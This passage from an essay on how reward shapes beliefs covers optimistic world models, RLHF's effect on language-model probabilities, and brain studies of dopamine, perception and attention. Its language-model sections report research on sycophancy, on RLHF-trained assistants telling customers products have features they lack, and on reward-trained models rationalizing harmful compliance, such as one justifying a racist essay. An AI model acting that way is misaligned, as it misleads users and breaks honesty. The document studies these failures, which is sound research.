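Training a model on a value signal alone also seems to work poorly. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026), which describes a robot controller, compared a world model that predicted only value with one that also predicted future states. The value-only model was faster, at 0.11 seconds per prediction, but predicted value less accurately. Even a designer who cares only about reward may therefore have a reason to make the model learn about the world. However, opinion in the field is still moving toward judging world models by the decisions they support. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that researchers should adopt this standard, and that those who score models on the quality of their generated video are repeating the old mismatch.

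### A small dose of optimism

None of these programs earns anything by expecting good outcomes. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, changed that deliberately. They added a term to DreamerV3's loss that makes the model more likely to imagine transitions with better-than-expected returns:

L_opt = − α Σ A ln p_φ(next state | state, action)

where A is the advantage, the amount by which the imagined return beats the critic's estimate, and α sets the strength of the optimism. This has the same form as the actor's loss given earlier, with the world model's probability in place of the actor's. (A further term keeps the model from becoming too certain.) The purpose is exploration, since an agent that underestimates an action may never try it and find out.

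Mete and colleagues set α to 0.0001. In the one-parameter example from the previous section, a reward term with that weight would move the agent's belief in approval from 0.2 to only 0.20006. The comparison is rough because their losses use different scales, but it suggests how a constant bias can be nearly harmless where the agent has plenty of data. Where the agent has no data, the prediction loss doesn't correct the estimate, so even a weak bias can raise it. The agent should therefore be most optimistic about actions it has not tried, and trying them should remove the optimism. In the theory behind the method, α also shrinks over time, slowly enough to keep the agent exploring, and the model converges on the truth. When Mete and colleagues raised α to 0.1 on a pole-swinging task, performance collapsed.

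With the small dose, the average score on 26 Atari games rose from 97% to 153% of the human level. This average overstates the benefit, because two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 54 of the 55 points gained, based on the paper's scores for each game. In Krull, the median score fell. The gains on some tasks with rare rewards are better evidence, because those are the tasks where exploration should matter.

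A designer can also introduce such a bias by accident. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) considers a single objective that combines reward with the accuracy of the model. If a designer lets the whole objective adjust every parameter, the model learns dynamics that produce larger rewards, and the part that estimates reward learns to give higher estimates. The agent could then overestimate both how likely approval is and how good it would feel.

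### What reward does to a language model's probabilities

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. At this stage, if the model gives an answer a probability of 0.2, it is predicting that such a text would continue with that answer 20% of the time. Developers then train the same weights on reward, without keeping a separate predictor. The reward is often derived from people's ratings of the model's answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

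Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting from the original model, so that the new one doesn't abandon everything it learned from text. Let π₀(y) be the original probability of an answer y, π(y) its new probability, r(y) its reward, and β the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximize

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. To find the best π, define

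π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y) / π₀(y)] + β ln Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π*(y)]

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second subtracts a KL divergence, so J is highest when that divergence is zero, which happens only when π = π*. The optimum is therefore

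π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Say the original model answers "Yes, your colleague will like the bridge" with probability 0.2 and "No" with probability 0.8. Raters reward "Yes" with 1 and "No" with 0, and β is 0.5. Then "Yes" gets 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48 and "No" gets 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the new probability of "Yes" is

1.48 / (1.48 + 0.8) ≈ 0.65

It would be 0.29 with a stronger penalty, β = 2, and above 0.999 with β = 0.1. Real training only approximates the optimum, but the formula shows the direction of training's effect.

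This is the reward-tilted distribution of Eysenbach and colleagues again, with exp(r/β) in place of the return. The tilt between two answers now depends on the difference between their rewards instead of the ratio, so adding 100 to both rewards would change nothing. As before, any answer with zero probability under the original model still has zero probability.

The formula doesn't show whether the model's beliefs have changed, because it fixes only how often the model gives each answer, and many different arrangements inside the network could produce those frequencies. The original 0.2 was a prediction, but the new 0.65 is only the rate at which the model answers "Yes". If "Yes" happened to be true and the raters knew it, the same training would have made the model more accurate. If "Yes" was merely pleasant to hear, the weights might still represent the colleague as unlikely to approve,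 while a later part of the network turns that estimate into a cheerful answer.

### Reasoning toward a rewarded answer

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so reward can shape the reasoning as well as the conclusion. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested what happens when a model rewarded for one kind of conclusion then receives instructions that favor the opposite. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, and three datasets, which contained 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, 288 choices between a safe option and a gamble, and 299 choices between a payoff now and a larger one later.

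Howe and Carroll made five experiments from these. In one, the model received reward for complying with harmful requests. In each of the other four, it received reward for one kind of choice, either the safe option, the gamble, the early payoff or the late one. For each training question, the model wrote 16 responses, each with its reasoning, and a scoring program graded them. Howe and Carroll used the best response as an example to imitate and the worst as an example to avoid, and repeated the process for ten rounds. The scores rewarded the right kind of answer in the right format and did not directly reward good or bad reasoning.

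They then tested the model on about 60 new questions per experiment. Each prompt included a "constitution", a list of principles opposed to what the model had learned. For example, a model rewarded for taking money immediately might be told to seek the greatest long-term benefit. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), based on signs such as logical jumps and vague statements. One author independently scored 50 examples to check these ratings. The two sets of scores matched exactly on 27 examples and were within one point on 46. When the scale was reduced to two categories, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.80.

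In all five experiments, the model followed the constitution less as training went on, and the ratings for motivated reasoning rose. One model chose an immediate payoff despite its long-term principles, arguing that it might not need the later payoff in a year. Another concluded that writing a racist essay would benefit society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism. The effect appeared whether training had favored caution or risk, so the original model's preference for one or the other can't fully explain it. A small model that Howe and Carroll used to check the answers sometimes accepted these rationalizations.

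The design made rationalization easier to see because, outside the HarmBench experiment, the prompt asked the model to state what it thought was the right response before going through the principles. The model complied more often when a stricter prompt told it simply to follow the principles, but in most experiments compliance still fell and motivated reasoning still grew with training. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on one small model, and all the training examples conflicted with the later instructions. The results are good evidence that rewarding conclusions can produce motivated reasoning, but they don't show how often ordinary training does so.

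They also don't show that the model came to believe anything false. The questions were mostly about what to recommend, and a model can argue for the early payoff without misjudging its size. Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from whether the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. A model might be sincerely persuaded by a biased argument, or it might write the argument after something else has determined the answer.

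In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave several families of models multiple-choice questions with a hint favoring one option. The models sometimes switched to that option and wrote a justification that didn't mention the hint. To detect these cases, Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a network's internal activity. A probe applied before the model wrote any reasoning predicted motivated reasoning as well as another language model given the whole chain of thought, which means that much of what decided the answer in these cases was already present in the network.

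*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports a more gradual process in models answering users who had suggested a wrong answer. Probes applied to the prompt predicted whether the model would give in with 55% to 68% accuracy, only a little better than chance. Accuracy rose by 8 to 18 percentage points during the reasoning. The experiments used different models and kinds of pressure, so both findings may be right. Written reasoning may sometimes defend an answer that is already likely and sometimes help to produce the answer. Neither finding shows how much of the behavior was caused by reward.

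### Whether the belief changes or only the answer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user rather than answer accurately. It is the closest parallel in language models to the footbridge agent's problem, because raters tend to reward what pleases them. But a sycophantic model may not believe what it says, like the agent in the earlier case that boasts to a friend about the bridge.

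Separating the two requires a measure of belief that is independent of the claim. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with an assistant in a simulated shop. The customer wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the price. The assistant had information that the product had the feature, information that the product lacked it, or no information either way. Liang and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF that rewarded customer satisfaction. The table gives the share of conversations in which Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature.

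| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

They estimated the model's belief separately, by asking it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recording the probability it gave to each answer. From this they calculated a "Bullshit Index",

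BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the model's belief and its claim. An honest model has an index near 0. So does a consistent liar, whose claims depend on its beliefs in reverse. An index near 1 means that the claims have little to do with the beliefs. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, and the model became much more willing to assert things to which it gave a low probability. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model didn't become confused about the truth so much as "uncommitted to reporting it".

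This shows that claims can diverge from beliefs, but it's weaker evidence that the beliefs didn't change. A correlation stays the same if every belief shifts by the same amount. If RLHF had added 0.1 to all of the model's probabilities that products had the desired features, r would be the same, even though that is the distortion in question. The multiple-choice answers also come from weights trained by reward, so reward could have changed them too. A stricter test would ask the model to predict something that depends on the truth and earns no approval, such as whether the customer will return the product.

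*BrokenMath* (2025) tests models on false mathematical statements that the user presents as theorems to prove. A model that attempts the proof might believe the statement. To check, the researchers asked one of the weaker models, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each statement, and it tried to in 97.7% of cases. Its original attempts therefore didn't come from a firm belief in the false theorems. But the test doesn't reveal what the model believed, if anything, because a model that argues whichever side it is assigned may have no view on the matter.

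A model's agreement with a user is informative only when the experimenter knows what the model would have answered alone. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore counts agreement as genuine when a user says that 18 − 12 is 6 and the model gives the same answer. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) applied a strict version of this rule. They selected science questions that a model answered correctly on its own, even with the options shuffled, but got wrong when the user named a wrong answer. They then copied internal activity from the run without the user's answer into the run with it, one part of the network at a time, to find which parts could restore the correct answer.

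In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the user's opinion began to affect the activity that would produce the answer from around layer 12, but the model retrieved its answer only from layer 17 onward. A small set of attention heads, components that move information from one part of the text to another, carried the opinion. When Chen and colleagues switched these off, the model mostly stopped changing its answers to match the user's opinion, and its accuracy on questions without an opinion barely fell. Two other models gave similar results, with the opinion spread over more heads. The weights evidently still contained the knowledge needed to answer correctly.

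The heads that retrieve the answer strongly encoded the correct option when the user gave no opinion, and the wrong option when the user favored it. The opinion seems to have redirected the retrieval itself, which is closer to a person honestly failing to recall a fact under pressure than to one recalling it and lying. When the user named no alternative and asked only "Are you sure?", a largely different set of heads was involved. Several of them strongly encoded the correct answer, and Chen and colleagues think they suppressed it. This case looks more like knowing the answer and not saying it. "Sycophancy" may therefore cover both a temporary change in what the model takes to be true and a change only in what it says.

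Researchers disagree about how to read such evidence. A 2026 paper by Manav Pandey reports that sycophancy and lying share a circuit, and its title says that language models know they're wrong and agree anyway. Chen and colleagues object that Pandey found the shared heads by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones, so the heads may simply track what is true. Their own results for finished models don't show how much of the mechanism came from reward, because a model could learn to defer to stated opinions just by predicting human conversations, in which people often defer.

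### Human motives and language models

If human motivated reasoning left enough traces in text, a language model might reproduce it without any reward of its own. Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* by repeating four political studies on ten models from five families. The original studies had 8,558 participants in all. In one, people read about an American energy law. Those who were told they would later have to justify their party affiliation moved toward their party's position, but those who expected to justify their opinion of the law did not.

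Pate and colleagues gave the models the same information and questions, and compared how the models' average answers varied across conditions with how people's did. They use "base" to mean models without an assigned personality, not models that have only learned to predict text. They found no strong positive correlation in any study. The highest correlations were moderate, such as 0.53 for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, and several were negative. The models also declined to answer so often that only 22 of the 40 possible model-study comparisons were usable.

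The models' failure to match people is not very surprising. Reminding people of their party influences them because they belong to it and get something they want by agreeing with it. A model with no assigned identity has no party, and nothing in the experiment rewarded it for taking a side. Howe and Carroll's models, by contrast, had received hundreds of rewards for one kind of conclusion, and their reasoning shifted toward whichever kind had been rewarded.

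## How far the brain keeps reward out of perception and concepts

In Byrnes's account of the brain, the cortex (its folded outer layer) learns to predict the next sensory input, while reward trains choices. If this is right, experience should change an animal's perception whether or not the animal is rewarded. Reward should also have little direct effect on what the animal sees or hears, even if it strongly affects behavior.

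### Visual learning with and without reward

Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, had mice run on a ball through virtual corridors whose walls showed natural textures, such as leaves or circles. One group was thirsty and could get water in the leaf corridor. A second group ran through the same corridors but never got water there, and a third saw only striped walls. Before and after training, the researchers recorded between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons at a time. For each neuron they calculated how well its activity distinguished the two corridors:

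d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₁/2 + σ₂/2)

Here μ is the neuron's average activity in each corridor and σ is the standard deviation. A neuron counted as selective if d′ was at least 0.3 in either direction.

After training, the medial visual areas, toward the middle of the brain, contained many more selective neurons. The increase was similar in the mice that never got water but didn't occur in the mice that saw stripes. Zhong and colleagues then introduced a second leaf pattern that brought no water. The thirsty mice gradually stopped licking for it, and their neurons came to distinguish it from the first. The same neural change occurred in the unrewarded mice.

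Reward did affect activity in the anterior visual areas, but only in the thirsty mice. Some neurons there grew more active as the mouse ran down the rewarded corridor and went quiet when the water came. In the second leaf corridor, they were more active on the trials when the mouse licked. These neurons seem to predict reward, which is compatible with Byrnes's account.

The unrewarded experience also helped mice learn later. In a separate experiment, 11 mice ran through the textured corridors without reward for ten days before they had to learn which one contained water. They began to tell the corridors apart on the first day they had to lick for the water. Seven mice that had seen stripes and five that had seen no corridors took longer, though all three groups did well by the fifth day.

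These results are good evidence that the visual cortex can learn fine distinctions without reward. They don't rule out a smaller effect of reward, since the main comparison involved only four thirsty mice and nine unrewarded ones. They also don't show that the learning was predictive, because neurons could adapt to frequent images in other ways. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* found that artificial networks resembled the mouse visual cortex most closely when they learned without labels, by a contrastive method. Such networks learn to tell images apart rather than to predict what comes next.

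Other experiments suggest that reward does reach the sensory cortex. In *Reward Association Enhances Stimulus-Specific Representations in Primary Visual Cortex*, Henschke, Dylda and colleagues (2020) reported this effect in the first cortical area to process input from the eyes, where Zhong and colleagues had seen little change in the number of selective neurons. Bao, Chan and Merzenich (2001) played rats a tone while stimulating a midbrain region rich in dopamine neurons, which respond strongly to unexpected rewards. The area of auditory cortex that responded to the tone grew, and the areas for nearby tones shrank. The rats didn't have to do anything for this to happen, so reward seems to affect perception directly.

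But a larger area for a tone probably means finer hearing around that pitch. A rat whose beliefs were tilted by reward would hear that tone when another one was playing, and a larger area doesn't imply this. As with the artificial world models, reward can determine where perception is accurate without making it optimistic.

### Dopamine and neutral surprises

Treating the auditory experiment as a case of reward training perception also assumes that dopamine stands for reward. The assumption has a strong basis. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) describe how recordings from monkeys in the 1990s matched the reward prediction error of reinforcement learning, the difference between the value an animal experiences and the value it expected. Most of the dopamine neurons fired more when a reward was unexpected, didn't react when it was fully expected,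 and fired less when an expected reward didn't arrive. Researchers have since repeated the finding in other species and tasks, but they have also found dopamine responses unrelated to value.

One experiment on rats used an effect called blocking. If a rat already knows that cue A leads to cue X, and then experiences A and a new cue C together before X, it learns little about C because X is no surprise. But when the experimenters used light to activate the rats' dopamine neurons just as X began, the rats did connect C with X, before any of these cues had been followed by food. To test for this connection, the experimenters later paired X with sugar pellets and then presented C alone. The rats checked the food cup more often than they did for a similar cue trained without light at the start of X.

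Dopamine seems to have helped the rats learn what followed C, rather than simply making C attractive. When the experimenters made the pellets nauseating, the rats responded less to C, so C had apparently led them to expect those pellets in particular. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports that rats learned what followed a cue in this way without the cue itself acquiring value. In a second part of the blocking study, silencing the dopamine neurons during the change from one neutral cue to the next prevented rats from learning the connection.

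Dopamine also responds to such errors naturally. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, while 14 rats experienced pairs of neutral cues without food. Every cue produced a burst of dopamine at first. The bursts faded with repetition, and faded faster for the second cue in each pair, which the first had made predictable. When the researchers reversed the order for another group of five rats, the bursts returned at once for the cues that were no longer predictable.

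Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman proposed in 2018 that dopamine carries a general prediction error, which covers reward among many other things. Not all the evidence supports this. The review *Neural Representation of Costs and Rewards in Decision Making* describes an experiment in which monkeys usually got either one drop of juice or three, so that two drops were surprising but no better or worse than average. The researchers found a signal for this neutral surprise in the prefrontal cortex, but not in the striatum or the dopamine-producing midbrain.

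If the general account is right, the artificial burst in the auditory experiment may have acted like a sensory surprise and made the cortex learn more about the tone. The experiment would then be weaker evidence that reward trains perception. But the account also makes it harder to keep reward out of perception. If a single chemical carries both sensory and reward errors, a surprising reward could strengthen whatever the cortex was learning at that moment, unless the receiving circuits can separate the two.

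### Payoffs and judgments of probability

Reward might have more influence on explicit judgments of probability than on the perception of textures. In *Neural substrates of cognitive biases during probabilistic inference*, Soltani, Khorsand and colleagues (2016) showed 37 people four shapes on each trial as clues to whether a red or a blue target would give a reward. One color gave rewards three times as often as the other, and the more rewarding color varied between participants. After making these guesses, they estimated how strongly one, two or four shapes predicted each color.

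Suppose blue was the better color. People's choices were biased toward blue, but their estimates for single shapes were biased toward red in all but one of the 37 people. Most of them thought that one particular shape predicted red when it actually predicted blue, even though they knew that blue was rewarded more often.

Soltani and colleagues explain the reversal by how people learned. Take a shape that appears equally often whichever color pays. A Bayesian who sees it alone should still give blue a probability of 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1. But people always learned from four shapes together, so each shape could absorb a share of those odds. If the shares are equal, each one multiplies the odds by the fourth root of 3, about 1.32. One shape alone then gives blue a probability of

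1.32 / (1.32 + 1) ≈ 0.57

which is too low, while four such shapes together give the correct 0.75. The participants' estimates did move toward the better color as the number of shapes increased, and the bias disappeared when both colors paid equally often.

In the model that Soltani and colleagues fitted to these results, reward trains the estimates directly by strengthening or weakening the connections that store what each shape predicts. But reward was also the feedback that revealed the right answer, so a purely predictive learner would have used it too. The error in the single-shape estimates arose from how often each color was rewarded, and it would be the same if nobody enjoyed the rewards. The error also favored the color that was rewarded less often, so it is a poor example of wishful thinking.

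Fischer, Bourgeois-Gironde and Ullsperger (2017), in *Short-term reward experience biases inference despite dissociable neural correlates*, came closer to showing payoffs pulling beliefs toward themselves. They had 24 people draw repeatedly from two urns, each of which was either good or bad in the long run. Charts on the screen showed how often each kind of urn produced each payoff, and some payoffs were misleading. A gain of 40 points, for example, could have a probability of 0.25 from a bad urn and only 0.10 from a good one. Someone who began with even odds and won those points should have become less confident that the urn was good:

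0.10 / (0.10 + 0.25) ≈ 0.29

After each draw, participants marked their belief on a scale. Everyone's beliefs generally moved in the right direction, but they moved less when the payoff and its implication conflicted, as with the 40-point gain. Gains and losses that were equally likely from both urns had no significant effect. The payoff therefore seems to have weakened the effect of unwelcome or confusing evidence, but not to have changed beliefs by itself. Habit might also explain part of the effect, since a source that has just paid out is usually a good one.

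Brain scans suggested that the brain only partly separates belief updating from reward. Activity in the upper striatum and at the front of the cortex followed the belief changes a Bayesian would make, while the lower striatum responded to whether a payoff was better than expected. The middle of the striatum responded to both.

### Seeing what one wants to see

The urn experiment relied on what people reported, and reward can bias a report without changing the belief behind it. An experiment on motivated seeing tried to separate the two. In a brain scanner, 30 people looked at images that blended a face with a scene, and earned 10 cents each time they correctly judged which was stronger. Before each image, a teammate or an opponent bet 40 cents on the answer. The participant won 40 cents if a teammate bet correctly or an opponent bet wrongly, and otherwise lost 40 cents. The bet's outcome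 depended only on the image, so the best strategy was to ignore the bet and answer accurately.

Participants tended to report whichever category, face or scene, would win them the bet, and those with a stronger bias earned less. Merely reading the word "face" can't explain the effect, because participants were more likely to report a scene when an opponent bet on a face.

The experimenters analyzed the answers with a drift diffusion model, which describes a decision as noisy evidence x accumulating until it reaches a threshold:

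dx = v dt + noise, with x = za at the start

The decision ends when the accumulated evidence x reaches 0 for "face" or a for "scene". Wanting to see a scene could raise the starting point z, so that the person needs less evidence to answer "scene", which is a response bias. It could also raise the drift rate v, so that the same image supplies more evidence for a scene, which would be a perceptual bias.

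Either bias can produce the same answers. For a perfectly balanced image, moving z from 0.5 to 0.55 raises the probability of "scene" to 55%. Raising v from 0 to 0.1 has the same effect if the thresholds are 2 units apart and the noise is at its standard level. But a change in starting point mainly affects quick decisions, while a change in drift affects slow ones as well, so the experimenters could use response times to tell them apart. The best-fitting model included both biases, although a model with only the drift bias fitted almost as well.

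The scans were consistent with this division. People with a larger bias in the starting point showed more activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the lower striatum, on trials when they gave the answer they wanted, and this activity began before the image appeared. The experimenters also trained a classifier to recognize faces and scenes from activity in the visual cortex. Its output was biased toward the category the person wanted to see, more so in people with a larger drift bias. The review *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing* likewise concludes that motivation biases perception and action through different systems.

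Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026) disagree in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*. They had 20 people follow two moving dots, one after the other, and say which was faster. For half of them, a correct "first" earned 10 cents and a correct "second" earned 1 cent, and for the other half the payments were reversed. Without the unequal payments, people's eye movements agreed closely with the speeds they reported, so eye movements could be used to measure perception separately from the answers. With the unequal payments, people's reports shifted by an average of 1.75 on the bias scale, but their eye movements shifted by only 0.04.

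The shift in the reports is unsurprising, because someone who can earn 10 cents for a correct "first" and 1 cent for a correct "second" should say "first" unless they are at least 91% sure that the second dot was faster. The absence of a shift in the eyes is more informative, but 20 people aren't enough to rule out a modest one. The 95% confidence interval for the average shift in the eyes runs from about −0.9 to 1.0, so the eyes could have had a bias half as large as the one in the reports.

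Wolf and colleagues also offer an explanation for the results with blended images. In another experiment, they had 24 people look either between the eyes of a face or at a prominent part of the house blended with it. People looking at the eyes judged the image balanced when it was 43% face, while those looking at the house judged it balanced at 49%. People who want to see a face may therefore look at the parts of the image that show one, and see those parts correctly.

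If so, motivated seeing belongs with the indirect routes. The scans are compatible with this, since brain areas that direct the eyes and attention were more active when people gave the answer they wanted. But Wolf and colleagues didn't offer rewards in the experiment that controlled people's gaze, so they haven't shown that the original effect would disappear if everyone looked at the same spot.

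### Liking as something to predict

Valence may influence beliefs through learning or by directing the eyes. Byrnes describes another path, in which valence is itself an input that the world model learns to predict. He thinks the brain treats valence like another sense, similar to hunger or the sense of where the limbs are. The world model predicts how good a thought will seem and learns from its errors, just as it does with sounds.

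This matters for concepts because people group things that have features in common, and valence would be one of those features. Byrnes's example is the word "cult", which many people apply only to close-knit groups they dislike. He objects only when someone insists that the word describes the group independently of anyone's feelings. Two people discussing "religion" may also have different concepts in mind, one with good feelings built in and the other with bad ones. Byrnes offers the idea as a hypothesis rather than an experimental finding, and one reader of his essay doubted that the brain needs valence as an input to form such groups.

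If the brain doesn't keep reward entirely out of its concepts, that would help explain the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone or something affects answers to specific questions about it. A person who likes Amazon will probably assign a lower probability to the company breaking antitrust law than a person who dislikes it. Psychologists also call this the affect heuristic, especially when the judgment concerns risks and benefits.

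In a 2000 study, Finucane and colleagues asked people to rate the risks and benefits of technologies such as nuclear power and food preservatives. The more useful people thought a technology was, the safer they tended to rate it, particularly when they had to hurry. Those who read that a technology had large benefits also tended to rate its risks lower. Finucane and colleagues thought that actual risks and benefits should rise together, since nobody would keep using a dangerous technology that did little good. They concluded that people were relying on their overall feelings about each technology.

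Byrnes accepts the results but objects that some people, when asked how beneficial preservatives are, may have given an overall verdict on them. If so, learning that preservatives are safer is a good reason to call them more beneficial, and the halo is partly a misunderstanding between the researcher and the participant. His objection doesn't explain every case, because feelings could still affect an answer to a question that everyone understands. A better test would pay people for accuracy and ask a question that leaves no room for an overall verdict, such as how many days a preservative keeps bread from going moldy.

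Even then, it can be reasonable to use valence as evidence. Good qualities often go together, so someone who likes a company's mufflers has some reason to expect good tires from it. Byrnes adds that people's feelings partly reflect such patterns. If murderers tended to wear purple shirts, people would come to dislike purple shirts, and that dislike would be weak evidence about a stranger who wore one. In Bayesian terms, liking something is evidence for a claim when, given everything else people know, they are more likely to like it if the claim is true than if it is false.

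The last condition is easy to break. Suppose the footbridge agent hears one rumor that the colleague is unfair, and such a rumor is three times as likely if she is unfair as if she is fair. Starting from even odds, the agent should give "unfair" a probability of 0.75. The rumor also makes the agent dislike her. If the agent then treats its dislike as a second, independent clue of the same strength, it counts the rumor twice, and the probability rises to 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1).

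### Preferences as predictions

Active inference, a predictive processing theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, rejects the division between reward and prediction that Byrnes's account depends on. It represents a preference as a prior belief about what the agent will observe, so it needs no separate reward signal. For example, an agent that wants approval expects to get it, and acts to make that expectation come true.

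The obvious objection is that such an agent could satisfy its expectation by deceiving itself. Suppose the footbridge agent wants approval strongly enough to expect it with probability 0.9, and then gets the colleague's curt reply, which is three times as likely if she disapproves. If the agent uses the preference as its prior, it concludes that she approves with probability

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.75

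Starting from even odds, the same reply supported only 0.25.

Supporters of the theory can reply that the agent should use its preferences only to compare plans. In the usual mathematical form, it interprets what it observes with an ordinary model of the world, then scores each plan by

G = KL[Q(o | plan) ‖ C(o)] + ambiguity

Q is what the agent predicts it will observe if it follows the plan, and C is what it prefers to observe. The ambiguity term penalizes plans that lead to uninformative observations. The agent picks the plan with the lowest G. Suppose it predicts approval with probability 0.2 if it submits the bridge now and 0.6 if it revises it first, and C assigns approval a probability of 0.9. The divergence of Q from C is then about 1.36 for submitting now and 0.31 for revising. If the plans are equally ambiguous, the agent revises the bridge, and it still believes that the present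 version would probably fail.

This answers the objection by keeping what the agent wants separate from what it predicts, so the theory keeps much of the protection that Byrnes's account provides, even though it has no separate reward signal. This defense is harder to apply to the theory's explanation of movement, in which the brain lifts an arm by predicting that the arm is already rising, and the muscles act to make this true. Until they do, the brain has to give less weight to the evidence that the arm is still.

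## Attention and the seeking of information

Attention affects how much a learner takes from the evidence it has, as when the brain ignores some of it to lift an arm. Information seeking affects what evidence the learner gets. Reward can influence both without changing the rule that corrects the world model. Byrnes gives the example of someone who wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent. Wanting to believe it isn't enough, but they can choose what to read, whom to talk to and what to pay attention to.

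### How attention changes what a model learns

Suppose that attention puts a weight a on each prediction error. The world model's loss is then

L(φ) = − Σ a ln p_φ(next observation | history, action)

An error with a large weight changes the model a lot, and an error with a weight of zero doesn't change it at all.

If the model has room to represent every situation separately, the weights affect only how fast it learns. Say the colleague likes 70% of the footbridge agent's sketches and 20% of its cost estimates. A model with a separate parameter for each will settle at 0.7 and 0.2 whatever the weights are, as long as neither is zero, but a small weight may make this take a long time. Suppose the agent starts at 0.5 and each reply moves its belief by a tenth of the weighted error. After 20 replies about cost estimates, its belief will average 0.24 if the weight is 1, and 0.45 if the weight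 is 0.1.

A model of limited capacity has to compromise. If it has only one parameter p for both kinds of work, and the agent sends equal numbers of each, the loss is lowest at

p = (0.7a₁ + 0.2a₂) / (a₁ + a₂)

where a₁ is the weight on sketches and a₂ the weight on cost estimates. Equal weights give 0.45, which is wrong by 0.25 about both. Weights of 9 and 1 give 0.65, which is nearly right about the sketches and wrong by 0.45 about the cost estimates. The model becomes accurate where the agent pays attention and crude elsewhere.

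In this case the crude estimate is too optimistic, because the agent attended to the work that usually goes well. If it had worried about its cost estimates and reversed the weights, p would be 0.25, and it would be much too pessimistic about its sketches. The agent's guess about work it neglects is poor, and can be too high or too low.

For attention to produce a consistent bias toward good news, the weights must depend on the outcome. Let q be the true rate of approval, and let a₊ and a₋ be the weights on approval and disapproval. The belief p stops moving when the upward and downward corrections balance:

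a₊ q (1 − p) = a₋ (1 − q) p

p = a₊ q / [a₊ q + a₋ (1 − q)]

If q is 0.2 and the agent gives disapproval half the weight of approval, its belief settles at 0.33. If it gives approval a weight of 5 and disapproval a weight of 1, its belief settles at 0.56, which is the reward-tilted belief from the earlier example where the rewards were also 5 and 1. So an agent that attended to outcomes in proportion to their rewards would end up with the same belief as one whose world model learned directly from reward.

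An agent can't easily ignore only bad news, because it has to recognize the news as bad first, and by then it has usually learned most of the content. Someone who looks away after reading "I'm not convinced" has still learned that the writer has doubts. An agent can more easily choose which subjects to attend to before knowing how they will turn out, but weights chosen that way don't favor good outcomes over bad ones. Reward-driven attention should therefore leave an agent ignorant more often than deluded. The main exception is mixed evidence. An agent may be able to tell from a glance at a long email which paragraph is friendly, and then skip the details of the unfriendly one.

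There is some evidence that people learn more about the features they attend to. Marković, Gläscher and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling the Evolution of Beliefs Using an Attentional Focus Mechanism*, showed 22 students pairs of cards that differed in color, shape and direction of motion. A computer chose one card in each pair according to one of these features, but was programmed to choose the wrong card on 20% or 30% of trials. The students divided $20 among the three features according to how likely they thought it was that the computer was using each one. Models that concentrate attention on some features, and learn more about those, explained the bets better than models without attention.

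The payments make this result harder to interpret. Students received whatever they had bet on the right feature in one randomly chosen trial. Someone who gave the features probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would expect to earn $7.60 by dividing the money in those proportions, but $10 by betting it all on the most likely feature. The students' bets may therefore have been more concentrated than their beliefs.

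### Attention to what used to pay

Reward can attract attention to things people are trying to ignore. Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011), in *Value-driven attentional capture*, had 26 people search for a red or green target among items of other colors and report the direction of a line inside it. For one target color, a correct answer earned 5 cents 80% of the time and 1 cent otherwise, and for the other color these chances were reversed. After 1,008 trials the payments stopped, and the task changed to finding the odd shape among six, with instructions to ignore color. On half of these trials, one of the other five shapes was red or green.

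People took an average of 665 milliseconds to respond when neither color appeared, 673 when the low-value color did and 681 when the high-value color did. The 16-millisecond delay was small but lasting. In another group, 240 training trials were enough to produce it, and it was still there in the 19 people who came back 4 to 21 days later. However, in *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture* (2011), the same researchers report that when the distractor was conspicuous in itself, the extra distraction due to its value disappeared over several hundred unrewarded trials.

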